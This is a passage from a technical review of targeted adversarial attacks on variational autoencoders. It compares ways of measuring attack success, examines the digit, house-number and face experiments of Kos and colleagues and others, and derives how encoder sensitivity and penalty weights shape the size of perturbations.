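"Adversarial accuracy" is ambiguous too. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) and *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) use it to mean the share of images on which the attack fails. If an untargeted attack fails on an image that was correctly labelled at the start, the label is still correct, so this measure agrees with $A$. A targeted attack also fails if the image ends up with a third label, neither the correct one nor the target. In the example, 55 of the 100 attacks failed, but only 40 images kept their correct label.

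Sometimes a paper's results leave its definition of success in doubt. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) trains a generator to produce adversarial images and defines targeted success as the share of test images that receive the target label. In its MNIST results, accuracy and success rate add up to exactly 100% for all ten targets, for example 3.00% and 97.00% when the target is 0. With target-class images left out, this requires every misclassified image to receive the target label (a matching rate of 100%) for every target. That is possible, but computing success as one minus accuracy would produce the same numbers without showing that the attack reached its target.

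### Success after a pass through the decoder

The rates so far describe the label that the head gives to the perturbed image's code. A person who sees only the decoded picture is affected if the picture has changed, whatever the head outputs. To estimate how often this happens, Kos and colleagues use the harder test mentioned earlier, a loop in which the reconstruction goes back through the encoder and the head labels its code. With $\tilde y_i$ for the resulting label, they define

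$$\mathrm{AS}_{\text{ignore-target}}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i\neq y_i],\qquad \mathrm{AS}_{\text{target}}=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[\tilde y_i=t]$$

Attack success (AS) is measured by two rates. The first is one minus the accuracy after the loop, and the second is the hit rate after the loop. The matching rate after the loop is the second rate divided by the first.

A perturbation may move the code to a point that the head labels as a 9 but the decoder still turns into a readable 4. This is a success under the direct hit rate but usually not under AS-target. The two AS rates can also differ widely. When Kos and colleagues attacked through the head with 4 as the target, AS-ignore-target reached 100% for some source digits while AS-target was 0% for all of them, because most of the reconstructions looked like 5s.

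Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues call evaluation with a classifier head quantitative but indirect. The head that classifies the reconstruction is the same network that the attacker used to compute the perturbation, and it outputs one of ten labels even when the reconstruction resembles no digit. Kos and colleagues accept the method if the head has high precision and recall on the target class. Kuzina and colleagues instead compare images using the multi-scale structural similarity index (MSSSIM), which measures similarity at several levels of detail and equals 1 for identical images. For a targeted attack, they compare the reconstruction of the perturbed image with the reconstruction of the guide. The index measures how similar the two reconstructions are, but not whether a classifier would change its label.

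When software classifies codes without decoding them, as in the surveillance example, the direct rates are the relevant ones.

### What an untargeted result implies

Let $A_u$ be the accuracy under the strongest possible untargeted attack at a given radius. A hit on any target is also a misclassification, so a targeted attack at the same radius has a hit rate of at most $1-A_u$. For example, if 80% of the images keep their correct label under every allowed perturbation, the hit rate is at most 20%.

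However, researchers usually cannot run the strongest possible attack, so the accuracy they measure under an actual attack may be higher than $A_u$, and the ceiling calculated from it may be too low. If a targeted attack on the same images causes more misclassifications than the untargeted one, the untargeted attack was too weak.

An accuracy of zero under an untargeted attack means that every image can be given some wrong label, but it doesn't guarantee any hit rate for a particular target. Suppose that, within the allowed radius, 4s and 9s can be turned into each other and every other digit can become only a 3 or an 8. An untargeted attack could then bring the accuracy to zero, but an attacker who wanted 1s would get none. The untargeted accuracy $A_u$ does set a minimum for the hit rate averaged over all targets. With $C$ labels, each image has $C-1$ possible targets, and at least one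 of them is reachable if an untargeted attack can break the image. The attacker can therefore succeed on at least $(1-A_u)/(C-1)$ of all pairs of image and target, which is 11% for ten digits and zero accuracy.

The measured success rate depends on how the target class is chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner distinguish a random wrong label (the average case), the easiest wrong label (the best case) and the hardest (the worst case). The best case is in effect an untargeted attack, since the attacker tries every wrong label and keeps the easiest. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) counts how many different target classes each image can reach. If an image reaches none, the untargeted attack has also failed on it.

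*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) shows how much the choice of target can matter on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded 97% of the time, with an L2 distortion of 1.027, when the target was the label the model considered least likely. It succeeded 90% of the time, with a distortion of 0.66, when the target was what the paper calls the next class. The least likely target required about one and a half times as much distortion. The success rates come from only 100 adversarial images per attack, so the gap between them is less certain.

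*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) found targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones, and noted that earlier papers disagree. An ideal targeted attack can't succeed more often than an ideal untargeted one, but the size of the difference depends on the model, the algorithm and the choice of targets.

### A fixed radius or the smallest perturbation

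One can fix a radius and count successes, or find the smallest successful perturbation for each image and report its size. If $r_i$ is the smallest size that gives image $i$ the target label, the hit rate of a perfect attack at radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$H(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1[r_i\le\varepsilon]$$

Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images have sizes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 6. The hit rate is then 40% at a radius of 1 and 80% at a radius of 2. A single radius gives one point on the curve of hit rate against radius. The mean size summarises the whole curve but is sensitive to outliers. Here it is 2.2, which is larger than four of the five sizes, while the median is 1.5.

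AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018) describes a competition that scored attacks by the average size of the smallest perturbations they found. Tabacof and colleagues estimated this minimum size for targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers by adjusting the distortion penalty until the target class was as probable as the original class. Any such measurement can only overestimate the true minimum, since a better attack might find a smaller perturbation.

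Two kinds of image distort the average. An image on which the attack never succeeds has no $r_i$, and leaving it out makes the model look easier to attack than it is. An image the classifier already gets wrong needs no change in an untargeted or best-case test. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the best-case attack needs a change of zero in 20% of cases.

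The average perturbation sizes reported by Kos and colleagues fit neither approach. They used one penalty weight for all the images in an experiment, so their mean L2 norm of 3.36 for digits measures how far the optimiser moved the images, rather than the minimum change needed for the attack to succeed.

### Norms and human perception

The L2 norm grows with the number of pixels, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. The root mean square deviation (RMSD) corrects for this:

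$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of input values, counting each colour channel of each pixel separately. An L2 norm of 3 gives an RMSD of 0.107 on a 28-by-28 greyscale digit, which has 784 values. On a 64-by-64 colour photograph, which has 12,288, it gives 0.027. The RMSD is never larger than the L∞ norm, and the two are equal only if every value changes by the same amount.

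None of these measures depends on where the changes are or what shape they form. Reducing the contrast of a digit so that every pixel changes by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8, and the digit stays readable. Turning eight black pixels white gives almost the same norm, but a row of eight white pixels could close the gap in a 3. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel gives a large norm, though a person still sees the same digit.

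Kurakin and colleagues note that many perturbations look like fine-grained noise to people, perhaps because fine detail is more salient to human vision, but blurring often reveals substantial coarse patterns. They also warn that a model trained to resist changes within an L∞ radius may still fail when the background changes a lot, even if the image is no harder for a person to classify. *Latent Magic* (2023) reports that changes made through a VAE's latent code were much harder to see than those made by PGD under an L∞ limit. Kuzina and colleagues also compare the original and perturbed inputs using MSSSIM, which should be close to 1 for a successful attack. MSSSIM is a formula, so only showing the images to people can establish whether they notice the change or still recognise the original class.

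### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to interpret a success rate or compare it with another.

- The kind of attack and the rule for choosing the target. Ten labels allow 90 combinations of correct and target label, or $n(n-1)$ for $n$ labels, as *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) points out. Kos and colleagues found some combinations much easier than others, and reversing a pair changed the result, so one average can hide a great deal.
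- The norm and the radius. For a penalised attack, which has no fixed radius, the report should give the penalty weight and the sizes of the perturbations.
- The pixel scale. A radius of 0.1 is about 25 of 255 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only about 13 if they run from −1 to 1.
- The exclusions, meaning whether the count includes images of the target class and images that were wrong before the attack.
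- The number of images and, if the encoder is random, the number of noise draws in the attack and in the final check. Kuzina and colleagues combined 50 clothing images with 10 targets to get 500 attacks, but their test on faces had only 15 images and 3 targets, or 45 attacks. A success rate near 50% on 45 independent attacks has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and attacks that share an original image are not independent.
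- The number of iterations, the step size and the number of restarts. Kurakin and colleagues report that an iterated targeted attack almost always reaches its target on ordinary classifiers if it runs long enough, so a low hit rate after a few steps may only mean that the attack stopped too early.

Cemgil and colleagues freeze the encoder, use its mean as the code and train a linear head without adversarial images. They then run PGD within a stated L∞ radius, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, to change the label to any other class. Because this attack is untargeted, one can calculate only an approximate upper bound on the targeted hit rate from their accuracies.

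## Does fooling the classifier also fool the generative model?

Fooling the classifier often does not fool the generative model. When Kos and colleagues attacked their digit classifier through the head, the head gave almost every image the target label. After the decoder reconstructed those images, the head classified only about a fifth of the reconstructions as the target digit.

### The digit experiment

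Besides the VAE-GAN, Kos and colleagues attacked two VAEs, one with a single fully connected hidden layer of 512 units and one with the same convolutional architecture as the VAE-GAN. They mostly show results for the VAE-GAN because it gave better reconstructions. For SVHN they used codes of 1,024 numbers instead of 50. As a control, they added random noise of the same magnitude as the adversarial noise, and the reconstructions did not change much, so an attack's effect depends on the pattern of the perturbation and not only its size.

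They then ran the targeted attack through the head once for each target digit, with the settings described earlier. In the text, they report an accuracy of 0% and a matching rate of 100%. Their detailed results show exactly this for targets 1 to 8. For target 9, the matching rate was 99.89%. Target 0 was the exception mentioned earlier, with a hit rate of about 93%.

The next table compares this with the results after the loop through the decoder and back. It also includes code matching, the attack that leaves out the head, whose goal is either the average code of the target digit or the code of one random image. All entries are percentages of images labelled as the target. Those after the loop are averages over the nine source digits, weighted equally.

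| Target | Attack through the head, before the loop | Attack through the head, after the loop | Matching the average code, after the loop | Matching one image's code, after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 75 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 16 | 60 | 71 |
| 2 | 100 | 12 | 93 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 14 | 84 | 19 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 91 |
| 5 | 100 | 29 | 86 | 91 |
| 6 | 100 | 36 | 83 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 25 | 77 | 95 |
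| 8 | 100 | 4 | 66 | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 13 | 55 | 95 |
| Average | 99 | 22 | 78 | 76 |

The hit rate before the loop barely predicts the hit rate after it. The digit 0 was the hardest target before the loop and by far the easiest after it.

Code matching did much better after the loop. Its perturbations were slightly smaller on average, so extra distortion can't explain the difference. The reconstructions show the same difference. When the target was 0, almost every image from the code-matching attack was rebuilt as a zero, while many from the attack through the head were not.

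For attacks through the head, averaged over all 90 pairs of source and target, the head labelled 22% of the reconstructions after the loop as the target, 30% as a third digit and 48% as the original digit. So in nearly half the cases, the head classified the reconstruction correctly even though it had mislabelled the code that the decoder generated it from.

All of this relies on the head's labels, which may differ from what a human viewer would see. When the target was 4, Kos and colleagues describe the reconstructions of attacked 5s as looking like a 0 or a 3, but the head labelled more than 96% of them as 5s.

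### Easy and hard pairs

The averages hide large differences between pairs. The attack through the head turned 83% of 4s into 0s after the loop, but only 1% of 0s into 8s. Reversing a pair often changed the result completely:

| Pair | Hit rate after the loop | Reversed pair | Hit rate after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 5 | 80.68% | 5 to 8 | 2.30% |
| 1 to 0 | 77.60% | 0 to 1 | 1.20% |
| 4 to 6 | 71.82% | 6 to 4 | 0.00% |
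| 3 to 5 | 62.62% | 5 to 3 | 18.39% |

The percentages are consistent with roughly 80 to 125 images per source digit, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. These differences are far larger.

Much of the asymmetry comes from the target digit. Almost every digit was easy to turn into a 0, but none was easy to turn into an 8. The source digit also matters. Attacks on 8s produced the target digit 43% of the time on average, compared with only 7% for attacks on 6s.

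Code matching was asymmetric too, even though the distance between two codes is the same in both directions. With average codes as targets, it turned every 1 into a 0 but only 11% of 0s into 1s. Kos and colleagues don't explain the asymmetry, but it is consistent with the linear estimate given earlier. Under that estimate, the size of the perturbation an attack needs depends on how strongly the encoder responds to pixel changes near the starting image, and this response can be much stronger near one digit than the other.

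The 0% rate for target 8 in the last column of the first table is the failure with a single guide image described earlier. It probably occurred because the loop itself didn't preserve the chosen 8. Passing the unperturbed guide image through the loop before the attack would confirm or rule this out.

### House numbers and faces

On SVHN, Kos and colleagues found no effective penalty weight for the attack through the head. They don't report the head's accuracy on attacked or clean images. They count an attack as successful only if the reconstruction changes, so the failure does not show that the head resisted the attack. The attack may have fooled the head without changing the reconstruction, as often happened on MNIST.

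Code matching worked on the same SVHN model, though less well than on MNIST. The hit rate after the loop averaged 51%, ranging from 96% when the target was the digit 5 to 8% when it was the digit 8. The generative model could therefore be fooled, but attacking it through the head was a poor way to do so.

A third attack compares the reconstruction of the perturbed image with that of a target image and backpropagates through the decoder as well as the encoder. One might expect it to be the best at changing the reconstruction, since that is what it optimises. On MNIST it was about as good as code matching, with an average hit rate of 76% when the target was an average image. (A second set of results for this attack is identical to the single-image results for code matching, down to the last digit of all 90 pairs. Kos and colleagues say this is expected because the target images are the same,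 but two different losses would hardly agree so exactly, and a copying error seems more likely.)

On SVHN, the decoder attack reached its target in only 3% of cases. By eye, about 5 of 100 of its reconstructions could pass for the target 0, compared with about 85 of 100 for code matching. The head mislabelled 8% to 43% of the decoder attack's reconstructions, but these rates depended much more on the source digit than on the target, which suggests they were mostly the head's ordinary mistakes on reconstructed images. If so, the SVHN head was much less accurate than the MNIST head, which could be another reason attacking through it failed.

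For CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, Kos and colleagues used codes of 2,048 numbers. They did not attack through a classifier head, because faces have no natural classes. The decoder attack gave somewhat better reconstructions of the target face than code matching did, the reverse of the earlier result.

Tabacof and colleagues also tried to attack the decoder's output but only managed to blur the reconstruction, so they attacked the latent code instead. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls code matching the most effective known attack on VAEs and says that resistance to it matters particularly when another task uses the encoder, as a classifier head does. A failed attack on the output is weak evidence that a generative model is robust, since on SVHN a different loss succeeded against the same model.

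### Why the head is easier to fool

The head assigns one of the ten digits to every possible code of 50 numbers, including codes that no image in the training set would produce. To change the label, an attacker only has to move the code across a boundary between two digits. The head's loss doesn't depend on whether any real 9 has a code near that of the attacked image.

The decoder learned to generate digits only from the kinds of code the encoder produced during training, so the attacker normally needs a code that resembles those of real 9s to get a convincing 9.

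A small example shows how far apart the two conditions can be. Suppose that codes have two coordinates, that those of 4s cluster around $(-2,0)$ and those of 9s around $(2,0)$, and that both clusters have a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate. A head that separates them has learned the margin

$$s_9-s_4=3z_1$$

and ignores $z_2$, which is the same for both digits. An attacker perturbs a 4 until its code is $(1,5)$. The margin is 3, so the head gives the label 9 a probability of about 95%, and its cross-entropy loss is only 0.05. But the code lies 5.1 units from the centre of the 9s, or 17 standard deviations. Nothing in training determined what the decoder should draw there. The attack through the head has little reason to continue, while an attack that matches the average code of the 9s still has a loss of 5.1 and keeps pulling $z_2$ back towards zero.

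Kos and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They suggest that the head sometimes misclassifies codes with great confidence when they represent inputs far from the training data, and that the decoder then fails to produce a plausible image. They say only that this appears to be happening, and they did not measure how far the attacked codes lay from those of ordinary images. The explanation accounts well for reconstructions that showed a third digit or a malformed image, but less well for the 48% that kept their original label. The codes for those may simply have crossed the head's boundary by a small margin and still resembled the source digit enough for the decoder to redraw it.

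VAEs do have empty regions that an attacker can use. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, attribute them to two competing terms in the training objective. The encoder cannot produce precise codes for each image and also fill the prior evenly, so it leaves regions of low or zero density where the decoder is unconstrained. A small change to the input can move the code into one of these regions. Their attacks were untargeted and judged by the reconstruction, so they show that an attacker can ruin the reconstruction this way, but not that an attacker can turn it into a particular digit.

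The decoder isn't reliably stable even near ordinary codes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* searches for small changes to the code that make the decoder collapse, and counts any deterioration of the output as success. Spoiling a reconstruction is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The claim that the decoder is harder to fool therefore holds for the targeted attacks of Kos and colleagues, but isn't a general fact about decoders.

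### Good reconstructions in front of a failing classifier

A decoder that still reconstructs the original digit under attack does not guarantee that the classifier is robust. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that there are data, an autoencoder and a classifier for which the reconstruction error is small even under attack while the classification loss under attack is large. They study an autoencoder placed in front of a large pre-trained model, so the classifier takes the reconstruction, not the code, as its input.

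The proof constructs such a case in three steps.

1. The data consist of finitely many labelled points, each at least $2\varepsilon$ from every other, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack radius.
2. The autoencoder is the identity, so it returns its input unchanged. Its error on a clean point $x$ is zero. On an attacked point $x'$ it returns $x'$, which differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Liu and colleagues let $\varepsilon$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which makes this error of order $1/n$.
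3. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of $1-\delta$ at each clean point, for some tiny $\delta$, and a probability of about $\delta$ everywhere else within the radius. The wide spacing of the points prevents these rules from conflicting.

With $\delta=0.001$, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.001 on clean points and about 6.9 on attacked ones. The reconstructions are nearly perfect throughout.

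No one would deliberately train this classifier, because it is right only at isolated points and wrong everywhere else, even arbitrarily close to them. The autoencoder copies its input, so it does not compress anything. As an existence proof, the result rules out any general guarantee that robust reconstruction implies robust classification, but it does not show how often trained systems behave this way.

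The attack in the proposition is untargeted, since it maximises the loss on the correct label. The construction becomes targeted if a chosen label $t$ has probability $1-\delta$ at every attacked point whose original has a different label. The construction also covers a classifier head that reads the code, because the code of an identity encoder is the image itself.

What makes the construction possible is that the classifier may change its output arbitrarily fast. If one forbids this, a guarantee does exist, but it concerns the code and not the reconstruction. Suppose the head's loss on the correct label can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance in the code space. Then, for an attacked image $x'$ with the correct label $y$,

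$$\mathbb E\big[-\log p(y\mid e(x'))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[-\log p(y\mid e(x))\big]+L\,\mathbb E\,\|e(x')-e(x)\|_2$$

which is a step in the proof of the main theorem of Liu and colleagues. With $L=2$ and codes that move by 0.1 on average, the attack can add at most 0.2 to the average loss. The bound is useful only if both factors are small. A smooth head doesn't help if the encoder magnifies small changes, and an encoder that moves little doesn't help a head as brittle as the one above.

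The paper's experiments test the idea on trained networks, again with untargeted attacks. They compare ARAE, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct well under attack, with the paper's own CRoPD, which is trained to keep the codes of clean and attacked images close together. ARAE's reconstructions look sharper, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the classifier behind ARAE kept only 7.73% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 40.31% behind CRoPD. On SVHN, ARAE did worse than an autoencoder trained without attacks, at 43.32% against 67.79%.

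The pattern is not uniform, since the two methods were within about one percentage point of each other on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The absolute figures may also be unreliable. AutoAttack, a suite of attacks designed as a stricter test than plain PGD, left CRoPD with 66.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above its accuracy under PGD. A stricter attack should result in lower accuracy, so AutoAttack apparently didn't work properly through the autoencoder, and PGD may also have missed adversarial images.

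### Separate tests for separate failures

A reconstruction can also change while the label stays the same. Kos and colleagues mention an attacker who wants the decoder to draw the same digit in a different style, perhaps to help with a forgery. A head that recognises digits would still output the correct label, because only the style would have changed.

Researchers therefore have to measure classification robustness and reconstruction quality separately, and define a successful attack according to the system being attacked. Kuzina and colleagues require an adversarial input to change both the encoder's distribution over codes and the decoder's distribution over images. Many of the perturbations that fooled the digit head would fail by that definition, even though they fully succeed against a system that classifies stored codes and never decodes them.

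Kos and colleagues report hit rates for code matching, including its best results, only after the loop. The 78% for average codes therefore does not measure the rate at which the head would mislabel the attacked images directly. That rate could be higher, since the attack through the head lost most of its hits in the loop, but finding it would require applying the head to the attacked codes.

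## Why are some perturbations visible and others not?

In the linear estimate given earlier, the smallest L2 change is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. A perturbation therefore has to be large if the code starts far from the target's region or if the pixels have little influence on the code. It can also be larger than necessary because the attacker's settings allowed it. Perturbations of the same size can be much more visible on some images than on others.

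### The margin to cross

How hard an image is to attack depends on how far its code has to move before the two labels tie, and on how much pixel change the encoder requires to move it that far. If the margin is 4 and falls by at most 2 per unit of movement, the code has to move by at least 2 units. A large margin alone does not make an image hard to attack. Multiplying all the head's logits by 10 raises the head's confidence scores and makes the margin ten times larger, but it also makes the gradient ten times larger, so the smallest change that swaps the labels stays the same.

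### The encoder's part, in a linear VAE

In the simplest VAE, the decoder is linear. It multiplies the code by a matrix $W$ and assumes that noise of variance $v$ then disturbs every pixel. Cemgil and colleagues discuss this model, probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), while studying whether encoders and decoders agree with each other. Its best possible encoder has the mean

$$\mu(x)=(W^\top W+vI)^{-1}W^\top x$$

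where $x$ is the image minus the average training image and $I$ is the identity matrix. What follows is this report's own derivation, not theirs.

The principal directions of a dataset are perpendicular directions in pixel space along which the images vary without correlation. Write $u_i$ for one of them, as a vector of length 1, and $\tau_i$ for the variance of the images along it. In the maximum-likelihood solution, which Tipping and Bishop published in 1999, each code coordinate corresponds to one principal direction, and the matching column of $W$ has length $\sqrt{\tau_i-v}$. (One may also rotate the code, but a rotation changes no distances.) The matrix $W^\top W+vI$ is then diagonal with entries $\tau_i$, so

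$$\mu_i(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\tau_i-v}}{\tau_i}\;u_i^\top x$$

The fraction is the encoder's gain, the distance that the code moves when the image moves one unit along $u_i$. With $v=0.01$, the gain varies as follows:

| Variance of the images along the direction | Gain | L2 pixel change that moves the code by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.011 | 2.9 | 0.35 |

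The prior causes this pattern by favouring codes with a variance of about 1 in every coordinate. The encoder therefore compresses a direction with variance 4, where the images have a standard deviation of 2, and stretches one with variance 0.02, where the standard deviation is only 0.14. As a result, a small change in a direction in which real images hardly differ has a large effect on the code. The gain peaks at $\tau_i=2v$, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt v)$, and falls to zero at $\tau_i=v$, where the model treats all variation as noise. Moving the code by one unit therefore requires an image change of at least $2\sqrt v$, twice the standard deviation of the assumed pixel noise.

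An encoder might produce a code with two coordinates, one for a direction with variance 4 and one for a direction with variance 0.02. Suppose the image has the code $(-1,-1)$ and the margin is $-(z_1+z_2)$, which equals 2. The margin's gradient with respect to the image has entries of size 0.5 and 5, so its length is about 5.02, and a change of length $2/5.02\approx0.40$ is enough to bring the margin to zero. About 99% of the change's squared length lies along the direction with variance 0.02. A head with the margin $-2z_1$, which ignores that direction, would require a change of length 2.0. The same encoder can therefore be easy or hard to attack, depending on which coordinates the head relies on.

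Matching a code takes a much larger perturbation in this model. If the guide image has the code $(1,1)$, both coordinates have to rise by 2. This requires a change of 4.0 along one direction and 0.4 along the other, an L2 norm of 4.02, which is about ten times what the attack through the head needs. Because the gains cancel, an exact match requires the attacker to add the entire difference between the two images along every direction that the code records, however sensitive the encoder is. The result looks like the guide, apart from details that the code leaves out. Exact code matching in a linear VAE is therefore visible unless the two images already look alike.

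If the head receives random draws, the sensitive direction loses its advantage. The encoder's noise has variance $v/\tau_i$, so its standard deviation is 0.71 in the sensitive coordinate and 0.05 in the other. Moving the code by three standard deviations takes a perturbation of size 0.42 along the sensitive direction and 0.30 along the other.

Real encoders are not linear, and their sensitivity differs from image to image. Khan and Storkey measure it with the matrix

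$$G(x)=J_\mu^\top J_\mu+J_\sigma^\top J_\sigma$$

where $J_\mu$ and $J_\sigma$ hold the derivatives of the encoder's mean and standard deviation with respect to the pixels. The eigenvector of $G$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small change moves the code most. In the linear VAE, the second term is zero and the eigenvalues are the squared gains, 25 and 0.25 in the example. Khan and Storkey took a single step along this eigenvector in standard VAEs trained on digits and clothing. The input images looked unaffected, but their reconstructions changed substantially. Their step sizes of about 0.52 and 0.74 are not L2 norms, because their formula also multiplies the step by the eigenvalue.

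These attacks were untargeted. The direction that moves the code furthest may lead to a label other than the target or leave the label unchanged, so a targeted attack depends on how sensitive the encoder is in the direction that makes the head output the target label. Training an encoder to be smoother reduces this sensitivity, so the attack needs a larger perturbation.

### Measured trade-offs

Tabacof and colleagues measured how much distortion it takes to change a reconstruction. They picked 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair by code matching, using 100 penalty weights between $2^{-20}$ and $2^{20}$. For each result, they recorded the size of the perturbation and the distance between the reconstruction and the target. They divided the perturbation sizes by the distance between the original and the target, so a perturbation of size 1 is large enough to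 turn the original into the target.

The reconstruction moved closer to the target almost in proportion to the distortion added to the input, with no point at which a little more distortion suddenly brought it much closer. Perturbations of the size that fools ordinary classifiers left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. The reconstruction stopped improving once the input's code practically matched the target's, well before the perturbation's size reached 1. MNIST images were much harder to attack than SVHN images, and VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders.

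A linear VAE would produce a similar curve. If the attacker adds a fraction of the required difference, the reconstruction moves the same fraction of the way toward the target's, until the codes match. If the code records 64% of the squared difference between the two images, the curve flattens at a perturbation size of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$.

Tabacof and colleagues attacked the ordinary classifiers mentioned earlier, whose logits also followed a roughly straight line. They suggest that converting logits to probabilities helps the attacker because it turns a modest change in the logits into a large change in probability. But the conversion preserves the order of the labels, so it doesn't affect when the label changes. A likelier reason classifiers are easier to attack is that the attacker can stop as soon as the target label ranks first. A reconstruction has no such threshold, so a partial attack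 only partly changes the image. A classifier head on a VAE's code does have this threshold, which explains why an attack on it can succeed with a much smaller change than an attack on the reconstruction.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues turned the trade-off into a score. They plotted the same two quantities, scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, and computed the area under the curve. An area near 1 means that the attack hardly approached the target even with heavy distortion. They used 20 image pairs from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, with 51 penalty weights per pair. Besides two standard VAEs, they tested DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up an image in steps and can use an attention mechanism to concentrate on one part at a time. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

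| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that no attack reconstructed the target well without immediately visible distortion. The scores show how much such a conclusion depends on the attack. DRAW without attention looks three times as resistant as the fully connected VAE against code matching, but about equally weak against the attack on the output. The decoder receives only the code, so a successful attack on the output must have moved the code. Suitable perturbations therefore existed, and code matching failed to find them.

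Later work found a counterexample to the claim that every targeted attack on a VAE needs visible distortion. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a VAE with many layers of codes, on CelebA faces, limiting the perturbation's norm (presumably L2) to 1. The perturbed faces had a similarity (MSSSIM) of 0.97 to 0.99 to the originals, but their reconstructions took on the target's hairstyle, smile and direction of gaze or head. When the attack matched the top one, two or four layers, the reconstructions were also more similar to the target's reconstruction (0.51 to 0.65) than to the original's (0.25 to 0.30). With eight layers, they were slightly more similar to the original's. The reconstructions were far from perfect copies, and the sample was small.

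### The penalty weight and the radius

An overly large radius $\varepsilon$ makes a perturbation more visible than necessary, as does a low penalty weight $\lambda$, though less directly.

Suppose that only two labels matter, that the margin is 4, and that each unit of L2 distortion lowers it by 5. A perturbation of size 0.8 is then enough. An optimiser that minimises cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the L2 norm doesn't stop there. It continues until another unit of distortion would cost as much as it gains, which happens when the head gives the original label a probability of $\lambda/5$:

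| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Target's lead in logits at the end | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 (the attack fails) | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.58 |
| 0.001 | 8.5 | 2.50 |

In the table's invented example, a weight of 0.001 gives a perturbation about three times as large as necessary. The excess only makes the head more confident in a label that a smaller perturbation would also have produced. Kos and colleagues used this weight for their attack on the digit head. The example doesn't show how much smaller their perturbations could have been, but a weight this low does little to keep them small.

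The optimiser's step size may have added to the problem. Adam's first step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. At a rate of 0.1, a first step that changes all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 2.8, if Adam works directly on the pixels and none of them reaches its limit. This is close to the average perturbation size that Kos and colleagues report after 1,000 iterations. Later steps can undo unnecessary changes, but only if the penalty outweighs the remaining gain from the loss.

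### Comparing the reported sizes

The average perturbation sizes of Kos and colleagues look quite different depending on the measure:

| Attack | $\lambda$ | Input values | L2 norm | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, through the head | 0.001 | 784 | 3.36 | 0.120 |
| MNIST, code matching | 1 | 784 | 2.96 | 0.105 |
| SVHN, through the head | 0.00001 | 3,072 | 1.77 | 0.032 |
| SVHN, code matching | 10 | 3,072 | 2.80 | 0.051 |
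| CelebA, code matching | 0.5 | 12,288 | 9.78 | 0.088 |

The perturbations on the faces had by far the largest L2 norms, almost three times those on the digits, but the change per pixel, measured by RMSD, was largest on the digits. Dividing each L2 norm by the square root of the number of input values reproduces the RMSD to within 0.001.

The smallest perturbations in the table come from the attack for which Kos and colleagues found no effective penalty weight. A small norm does not count in an attack's favour if the attack did not work. The penalty is also unlikely to have kept these perturbations small, since a weight of 0.00001 barely penalizes distortion. Perhaps the head's loss was already close to zero, or the gradients were too weak or erratic to guide the attack. The head's labels for the attacked images would show which.

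Kos and colleagues don't state their pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an RMSD of 0.120 corresponds to about 31 of 255 brightness levels. If they run from −1 to 1, it corresponds to about 15. A scale from 0 to 255 is very unlikely, because the SVHN perturbations, whose average RMSD was 0.051, would then average a twentieth of one brightness level, yet some of them changed what the picture appeared to show. The range is therefore probably one or two units wide, so the strength of the perturbations is uncertain by a factor of two.

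The face results allow a rough comparison with Kuzina and colleagues, who limit perturbations to a size of 1. For 64-by-64 colour images, that limit means an RMSD of at most 0.009. On the same pixel scale, it is about a tenth of the 9.78 that Kos and colleagues report. The models and standards of success differ, so this doesn't prove that the larger perturbations were bigger than necessary, but they clearly aren't the minimum for faces in general.

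### More pixels

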